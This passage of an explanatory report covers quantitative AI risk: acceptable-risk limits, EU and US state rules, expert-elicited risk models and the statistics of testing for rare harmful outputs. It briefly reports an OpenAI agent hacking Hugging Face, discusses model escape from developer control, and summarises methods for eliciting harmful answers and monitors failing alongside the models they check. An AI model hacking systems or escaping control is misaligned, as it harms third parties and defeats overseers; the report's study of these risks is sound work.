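| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from misuse | Not stated | Less than 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated | Less than 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and said it attached no risk acceptance criteria to its exploratory thresholds for misaligned models.

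These scores measure what companies have promised in one kind of document, not how safely they behave. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they checked whether a commitment was present but not whether it was good, so a company could earn marks for publishing a reckless limit. The researchers work at SaferAI, which also produced the criteria and helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework. The scores are also going out of date, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version they assessed. But the finding that matters most here needs little judgement, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

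### What the law requires

European law goes furthest in making companies define acceptable risk. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Signatories must compare their risks with measurable tiers they defined in advance, and may release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable. But they decide for themselves what is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code is more specific about management, requiring providers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, including oversight and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

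The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests on 24 August. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the office has to enforce the rules using definitions that are partly the providers' own. Fixing the tiers in advance still has some value, because a provider can't loosen them just before a release without anybody noticing.

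New York and California have put numbers on the harm but not on its probability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and "material" chance that a frontier model will help to cause a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists the routes that count: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

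Under the hypothetical limit, an accident with 50 casualties could have a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The state laws don't require anyone to say whether a "material" risk is one in a million or one in ten. They mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which adds that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks, since it is easier to prove that a company exceeded a stated probability than that it accepted an "unacceptable" risk.

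A definition built on large-scale harm can also leave out the events regulators could learn most from. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In New York, loss of control makes an event a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. As with rocket mishaps, a test based on actual harm leaves regulators with little to investigate.

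No state yet sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. In September, California's governor told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks, among other measures. The federal government, which has a task force that challenges state AI laws, would probably resist any binding requirement.

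### Who should choose the number

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit, and Campos and colleagues would have them do so through a democratic process. The main reason is that most of the people at risk are not the company's customers or shareholders. They can vote for a government but have no say in a company's safety policy. A company also profits from a looser limit, and if each company chooses its own, the most cautious one may lose business to the least cautious. Governments also have some useful information of their own, such as intelligence about who might carry out an attack.

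The case for developers is that they understand their models better than anyone else and can change a policy within weeks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Governments may also lack the staff to do more. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

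These are good reasons to let developers estimate the risk and choose the safeguards, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Knowing how a model works doesn't help anyone decide how many strangers it should be allowed to hurt. A limit on casualties also wouldn't go out of date with each new model, as a rule about particular safeguards might. Staffing is a more serious problem, because companies are encouraged to produce low estimates if nobody can check whether they meet the limit.

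Governments are not impartial either. The FAA, for example, has a duty to promote launches. But it had to publish its reasons for the launch limit and answer objections, such as ACTA's complaint about rounding. No AI company has had to do this, and Stelling and colleagues found none that documented how it decides what risk to accept.

Until a government sets a limit, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Companies could do this now, without better estimates or a new law. If a company said it would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident with 1,000 casualties, people could work out that this averages one casualty a year and tell the company what they thought.

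## Estimating AI risk from scenarios and expert judgement

Applying a limit to a particular AI system requires an estimate of how much harm it will do. A launch analyst traces a rocket failure from the first fault to the people underneath. The equivalent for AI is a *risk model*, a chain of steps from a hazard to a harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. The arithmetic is no harder than it is for rockets, but hardly anybody has measured the inputs, so analysts mostly have to ask experts for them.

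### A risk model, step by step

The analyst starts with a scenario that specifies who causes the harm, whom they attack and how. For example, criminals might shut down hospitals' computers and demand a ransom. She breaks the attack into steps and estimates each one twice, once as if the AI model did not exist and once as if the criminals could use it.

| Factor | Without the AI model | With it |
|---|---|---|
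| Criminal groups that try this attack | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of getting into a hospital's network | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Chance of disabling its systems after getting in | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average casualties per successful attack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Expected casualties per year (the product)** | **2** | **5.6** |

No factor rises by more than half, but expected casualties almost triple. The increase, about 3.6 casualties a year, is the model's marginal risk. The analyst can multiply the chance of getting in by the chance of disabling the systems, even though the second step depends on the first, because the second probability applies only to attackers who are already inside.

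To apply a limit on added casualties, an analyst needs to know how many groups of attackers there are, as well as how much the AI model multiplies the risk, which here is by 2.8. If the analyst has overestimated the number of groups tenfold, the ratio is still 2.8 but the model adds only 0.36 casualties a year. An expert who knows how much AI helps an attacker may not know how many attackers there are.

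Real risk models use a range for each factor instead of a single figure. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer picks a value at random from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is.

### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

SaferAI, which produced the criteria for scoring companies' safety frameworks, began with one step of one attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in making and deploying malware with the help of an AI model. They described the model's ability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that developers use to test models. Each expert looked at a puzzle, assumed it was the hardest the model could solve, and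 estimated the criminals' chance of success.

Professional forecasters put the chance without AI at 25%. It rose to between 30% and 35% with the models of early 2025, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve almost the whole set.

That last range is wide largely because the experts disagreed about what the puzzles prove. They worked in two groups. One reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. The other thought that real malware work is messier than a self-contained puzzle. For the second-hardest of the five puzzles in the study, three experts in the first group settled on 55% to 60%, while two in the second group said 33%. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't help. They recommended *uplift studies*, which directly measure what people achieve with and without a model.

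SaferAI then modelled whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes its general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. Each risk model has the same four main factors: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, because the researchers assumed that an attack fails if any step fails. They measured damage in dollars, so the results would have to be converted before anyone could compare them with a limit on casualties.

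In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The researchers had picked only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, which weakens this result as evidence. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. One reason given was that unreliable tools could hinder a skilled attacker. The fall was also partly an artefact, because the estimators often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those for the world without AI, which cut out the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average.

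Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer in the roles of five invented experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed from the human experts' by only 6% on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, such differences could make the human estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

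The simulated experts also sometimes expected less harm from a more capable AI model, which makes no sense because their instructions stated that this model could do all the easier tasks as well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method is circular, since it relies on AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

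### Choosing, calibrating and combining experts

Researchers use *structured elicitation* to avoid some common faults of committees, such as deference to the most senior person. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates with reasons, read the others' responses, and estimate again. SaferAI used a variant in which the experts discuss the question to clear up misunderstandings but don't have to agree. In the later study, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. In the pilot, one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after discussion.

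Finding experts is difficult because few people know both AI and the type of attack being assessed. SaferAI invited 20 people to its pilot. Seven stayed to the end, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misread the question. For the later study they approached 43 people and recruited nine. People who agree to spend weeks on such a study may take the risk more seriously than those who decline.

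An expert is *well calibrated* if the things she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Testing this requires questions with known answers. Murray and colleagues had no such questions, so they used a weaker test of whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, so only some experts were less sure when they disagreed with the group.

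The researchers then have to combine the answers. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is 2.3%, almost eight times as high. If all five deserve equal trust, the mean is the right figure for a limit on expected casualties, because the median would still be 0.3% if the highest answer were 90%. But the mean depends almost entirely on one expert's answer.

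SaferAI gave its experts equal weight. In each run of the simulation, the computer picked one expert and took every factor from that person, so that a pessimist's high figures stayed together. For quantities with no natural maximum, the researchers used a curve with the mean

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the most likely number of criminal groups is 20 but the range runs from 10 to 150, the mean is 40. An analyst who simply multiplied everybody's most likely values would therefore get too low a total.

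A bigger panel doesn't solve these problems. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for each of 18 kinds of AI risk. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion, and surveying more experts would narrow it even if they were all wrong. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

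The definition of catastrophe was also broad, covering more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, and intangible harm on a similar scale. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Two experts could therefore both answer 10% while thinking of very different events.

### Predictions and a laboratory trial

Researchers can seldom check such estimates against what happens. The best check so far comes from a randomised trial in biology run by Active Site, a nonprofit, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making viruses. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models from the summer of 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters with a record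 of accurate predictions across many subjects, how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, so the models may still have helped a little. But if they had raised the success rate to 27%, the chance of a result this low would have been about one in a million. The virologists, who knew the work best, gave the least accurate estimates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

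Experts have also underestimated how well AI would do on a test. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters, most of whom thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Experts in the other survey overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in a laboratory. A risk model needs estimates of both test performance and help to beginners, and the errors in them may not cancel out.

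The two surveys' results are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet their median forecaster also said 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The panels were different, but the later estimate does not show the fivefold increase that the earlier panel expected.

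The later forecasters also disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. When 65 of them learned the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. AI models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so a repeat of the trial could turn out differently.

### What five uncertain factors do to the total

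In the hospital example, suppose the analyst is sure that the AI model multiplies the risk by 2.8 but unsure of the five factors themselves. For each one she gives a 90% range whose top is ten times its bottom, with her estimate in the middle on a logarithmic scale. If her uncertainty is *lognormal*, meaning that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, she can work out the range of the product. Each factor's range is one power of ten wide. The widths of independent factors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

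√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 = 2.24 powers of ten

10^2.24 ≈ 170

The product's 90% range is therefore 0.28 to 48 added casualties a year, with the top about 170 times the bottom. The estimate of 3.6 could be too high or too low by a factor of 13.

Better evidence on one factor would still leave much of the uncertainty in place. If a study narrowed one factor's range from tenfold to twofold, the product would still have a range of about 105-fold.

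The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and they probably aren't. If an AI model is better than expected at one step of an attack, it is likely to be better than expected at the others too. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Estimating the correlations is a lot of work, since five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45. The table shows how much the correlations matter for five factors.

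| Correlation between each pair of factors (logarithms) | Top of the 90% range divided by the bottom | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 7,500 | 39 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 460 |

These figures are somewhat too high for the hospital example, because two of its factors are probabilities and can't exceed one. The last column matters because a limit on expected casualties applies to the mean. The analyst's 3.6 is a median, and the mean is about 12 even if the factors are independent.

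The closer the estimate is to the limit, the more precise it needs to be. Under the hypothetical limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties a year for each company, the uncertainty makes no difference, because even 0.28 is 2,800 times the limit. If the limit were 5 casualties a year, the estimate would be too uncertain to tell whether a company met it. To be 95% confident of meeting any limit, a company would need a median estimate 13 times below it, or about 86 times below it if the correlations were 0.5. In the earlier rocket example, which had four inputs each uncertain by a factor of two, the typical combined error was a factor of four.

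As with rockets, a regulator who distrusts the estimate can require its upper bound to stay within the limit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) also mentions using the lower bound instead, to avoid unnecessary regulation. Using the lower bound is harder to defend when the people at risk never agreed to bear that risk.

Some published estimates are so far above the hypothetical limit that even large errors would not bring them below it. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, considers what would happen if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a dangerous pathogen and plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers reached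 similar medians, though with high uncertainty. If the estimate were a thousand times too high, the true figure of 12 deaths a year would still be 120,000 times the limit. Whether the risk exceeds the limit therefore depends mainly on whether AI really gives people these abilities, and the laboratory trial suggests that in mid-2025 it did not yet help beginners much.

### Missing scenarios and attackers who adapt

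A risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this their main complaint about companies' safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. They argue that the risks people can describe are neither a complete list nor a representative sample. An AI system's abilities tend to improve together, so a model that reaches a listed danger level may well have reached another that nobody listed. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the part they can't describe.

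The OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face is already an example of this. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios begin with a human attacker, because SaferAI set out to model misuse, so adding up their risks would have left out an event like this. Most organisations don't list even misuse scenarios systematically, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The 22 experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk, which can help to compare safeguards but are poorly suited to showing that a system is safe enough.

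One response is to search for scenarios more methodically. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how a plant or spacecraft could fail. The assessor works through the AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from well-known scenarios. She traces paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. This should find scenarios that brainstorming would miss, but it can't show that none are left, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample margin for any that remain.

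The size of the margin depends on f, the fraction of the total risk that the listed scenarios make up. The total is the sum of their risks divided by f, so an analyst who thinks that f is between 10% and 90% should multiply the sum by between 1.1 and 10. That is a smaller uncertainty than the factor of 170 from the five factors, but only if her guess about f is right, and MIRI's authors would probably say that f could be far lower. Collman and colleagues note that the petroleum industry, when it investigates an accident, often distinguishes risks that the company had documented from those it had not. AI developers could do the same for their incidents to help estimate f, though the results would be an imperfect guide because small incidents may be easier to foresee than catastrophes.

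Unlike falling debris, attackers also react to safeguards. Suppose an attack has a 3% chance of success by one route and a 2.5% chance by another, and a developer blocks the first. In a fixed risk model that includes only the first route, the expected harm falls to zero. If the attackers switch to the second route, the expected harm falls by only a sixth.

Defenders also adapt, but Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. They also assumed that attackers could get around any safeguards on the AI model. Both choices tend to make the estimates too high, while the missing scenarios make them too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement among their experts that analysts should update a risk model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, as well as on fixed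 dates. The experts also doubted that the field has enough people to keep up.

### The case for writing the numbers down

Engineers were too optimistic about new rockets even though they had the record of earlier ones. There is no such record for an AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model can be validated only by comparing it with outcomes, but the purpose of the model is to prevent those outcomes. A figure like "3.6 casualties a year" may therefore suggest more knowledge than its author has.

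Wisakanto and colleagues deal with this by asking for bands instead of exact figures, such as one for each power of ten. Bands show the uncertainty more honestly, but the resulting range is still wide. If an assessor puts the yearly chance of an accident between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the deaths it would cause between 1,000 and 10,000, the expected number of deaths is anywhere from 0.1 to 10 a year.

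Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that a company picks a level of acceptable risk, knowingly or not, when it decides which safeguards a given level of capability requires. It describes a typical argument in which one person says a model could cause more than a million deaths despite its safeguards, and another puts the chance of that at 5% and considers this acceptable. That is at least 50,000 expected deaths, but someone reading a framework that merely calls the safeguards "adequate" wouldn't see that figure. They also couldn't tell whether the two people disagree about how likely the deaths are or about how many are tolerable.

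SaferAI also points to nuclear power, where the first estimates were poor, but publishing them drew outside criticism and the methods improved. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because reactor engineers could test pumps and valves, whereas most of the numbers in an AI risk model are opinions about other people's behaviour. These estimates will improve only if somebody checks them, as Active Site's trial did for one step. Without written forecasts, nobody would have learned that the virologists' median for novices with AI models was nearly eight times too high.

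MIRI's authors also want published risk estimates, even if they are guesses. They expect honest estimates to show that AI development is too dangerous to continue, and they suspect that this is why companies don't publish any. A company that published estimates would have an obvious interest in keeping them low. Some experts at the workshop therefore wanted developers to produce the first risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it. The workshop's participants also warned against letting the same organisation advise a developer and later audit it.

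Rough estimates are already good enough for some decisions, such as a developer's or hospital's choice between safeguards. In the hospital example, halving the attackers' chance of disabling a hospital's systems would halve the casualties, whether there are 25 criminal groups or 250. The developer or hospital would still need to know how many groups there are to show that the remaining risk is within a limit.

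## What testing can show about rare AI failures

Some of the numbers in a risk model can come from testing instead of from experts. Before release, a developer can send an AI model millions of requests and count how often it does something harmful. This works well for a failure that happens once in a thousand requests. But a failure rare enough to satisfy a strict limit will probably never appear in the tests, and the developer then has to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

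### Three divided by the number of tests

The formula behind the FAA's figure of 87,000 flights also works for AI models. Suppose a model gets through n test requests without a failure, and the requests are independent of one another and typical of real use. If p is its chance of failing on each request, the 95% upper confidence bound comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A single failure during the tests would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

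| Test requests without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

To show that the model fails no more than once a day on average, the developer needs to test it on three days' worth of traffic without a failure. The same three-to-one ratio holds for any period. Since developers normally test a model on far fewer requests than it will later receive, a test without failures before release can't show that the model won't fail in use.

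A yearly limit on rare accidents is much further out of reach. Under the hypothetical limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties a year, an accident with 1,000 casualties may have a probability of at most 1 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Showing this by testing alone would take

3 / 0.0000001 = 30 million system-years

without such an accident. The "system" here is everything the company has in service, because the limit covers the company's total risk. If its customers run a million copies of the model, a year of testing on a million copies counts as one system-year.

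### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Software engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Software fails when an input triggers a fault that was in the design from the start, not because it wears out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) treated those inputs as random and calculated how long it would take to test a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. That would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running together.

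They found one exception, a system that receives only one input a day. If a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. This could help with an AI system that makes a few important decisions, provided somebody can quickly tell whether each one was right, but not with a model that answers a billion requests a day.

Fixing each fault and projecting the improvement forward doesn't solve the problem, because each repair makes the program fail less often, so the next fault takes longer to appear. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

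Two guidance computers that run the same faulty software fail together. Having separate teams write different programs that vote on the output helps less than engineers hoped, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

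An AI developer who uses one model to check another's answers has the same difficulty. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000 and the checker misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 100 million, but the requests that make the model fail may also make the checker fail. To confirm the combined figure directly, the developer would need 300 million tests with no dangerous answer getting through.

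### What a clean run says about the next one

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the same question from the observer's side. Their observer has no prior knowledge of the software, so she treats every failure rate as equally likely. If the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, she should put the probability that it runs for a further time t at

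t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To be 95% sure that it will get through a given period without a failure, a tester needs to have seen a failure-free run 19 times as long. By the same calculation, an AI model that has handled ten million requests without a failure has about a 1% chance of handling the next billion without one.

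A developer usually knows more than this observer does, but that knowledge has to be very strong to make much difference. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants a 50:50 chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. She essentially has to believe the system has that chance before she starts testing.

That belief could come from the developer's track record. By a similar calculation, if a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so eight successes in a row would justify 90% confidence in the ninth. But a success here means a product that was as reliable as required, and nobody can confirm that for any of the eight without the same impossibly long tests.

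Mathematical proof can replace some testing when engineers can state exactly what a program must do. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. To prove a chatbot safe, someone would first have to define formally which answers are harmful in every context.

### Conservative Bayesian methods

*Conservative Bayesian inference* doesn't require assessors to say how likely they think every possible failure rate is, which few can honestly do. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the assessor states only the beliefs that her evidence supports, such as some confidence that the software has no faults. The method then uses the full set of beliefs that gives the most pessimistic answer while remaining compatible with what she stated. Salako (2025),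 in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives such worst cases for the probability that software will continue to work without failure.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, before any tests, that a program can never fail, and has no opinion about how often it fails otherwise. The program then passes ten million tests. In the worst case, the least helpful possibility for the other 10% is a failure rate just low enough to have escaped the tests but high enough to matter later. The results are:

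| Next stretch of use | Chance of no failure, observer without prior knowledge | Worst case for an assessor 90% sure of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million requests | 50% | 97% |
| 1 billion requests | 1% | 90.5% |

The second assessor is much more confident, but she already had nearly all of her confidence about the billion requests before testing. Ten million tests without a failure raised it from 90% to 90.5%.

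The method's main advantage for a regulator is that it makes this dependence easy to see. An assessor can't hide a convenient assumption in the shape of a curve, and a critic can ask where the 90% came from. Engineers might be able to justify such a figure for a short program that shuts down a reactor, because they can examine all of it. It is hard to think of evidence that would make anybody 90% sure that a language model can never give a dangerous answer. The assessor could instead claim to be 90% sure that the failure rate is below some tiny number, but she would need evidence for that too.

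### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Researchers have tried to learn more from each test by using *importance sampling*, in which they test failure-prone inputs more often than those inputs occur in real use, then correct the estimated failure rate for the difference. Suppose a model fails on half of the prompts that contain a certain word, and the word appears in one prompt in 10 million. Random tests would almost never include it. If a researcher puts the word in half of her test prompts, a quarter of all her tests will fail. The word is 5 million times more common in her tests than in real use, so she divides her failure rate by 5 million and gets the correct rate, one failure in 20 million prompts.

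Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two versions of this on very small language models. They estimated how often random strings would make a model produce a particular *token* (a word or part of a word) as its next output. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times for each type of text, and they kept tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 runs and once in a billion. They then gave each method about 65,000 runs to estimate these probabilities. Random sampling would need about 15,000 times as many runs before the rarest tokens could be expected to appear even once.

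They also tried *activation extrapolation*, which does not require anyone to find a failure. They recorded the numbers inside the model just before it produced an output, fitted a probability distribution to them, and calculated how often the numbers would reach values that produce the rare token. In one version, they split each record into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and paired every first part with every second part, so that 65,000 records yielded about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

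For the largest of the three models, the better form of importance sampling was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, the recombination method by a factor of about 9, and the best fixed guess for all tokens by a factor of 14. Even the factor of 5 makes importance sampling look more accurate than it would be in real use, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates using other tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and somebody assessing a real model for disasters would have no known probabilities to use this way.

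They still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen code, but it is easy to calculate how often that code should appear. An AI model might contain a failure that is equally hard to trigger on purpose. But their experiments covered single tokens and random text, which are very different from an agent carrying out a harmful plan.

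### Forecasting from the worst requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that it refuses at first may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The researchers therefore measured the probability that each request produces the harmful behaviour, and studied how the highest probability grows with the number of requests.

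If Q(n) is the probability for the worst request expected among n, they found that −ln Q(n) tends to fall by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose it is 10 for the worst of 100 requests and 8 for the worst of 1,000, a fall of a fifth. The forecast continues like this:

| Number of requests | −ln Q(n) | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 0.005% |
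| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 | 0.6% |

The researchers fitted the line to the ten worst requests in a test set. They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

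Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence. This takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that counted useful answers more generally, the average error was only about 1.5-fold.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion would take six. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but nobody has checked this, and they fit their line to ten points. Such a forecast is still better than a clean test result alone, because a developer can use it to anticipate a failure that didn't occur in the tests.

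### What newer work has found

A later method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity, collected harmful answers from that version, and corrected for how much less likely the original was to give them. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

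They also showed that testing only one answer per request can be misleading. When they gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests and took its most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% had produced at least one. Their method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge the answers, and they used it on fairly small models. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000.

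Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to the model's weights. They send a model random prompts, keep the ones that lead to the worst behaviour, and search nearby for prompts that do at least as badly. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They tested this on two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 runs. In those two models they measured excessively long answers, which waste money but seldom hurt anyone. The probabilities refer to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

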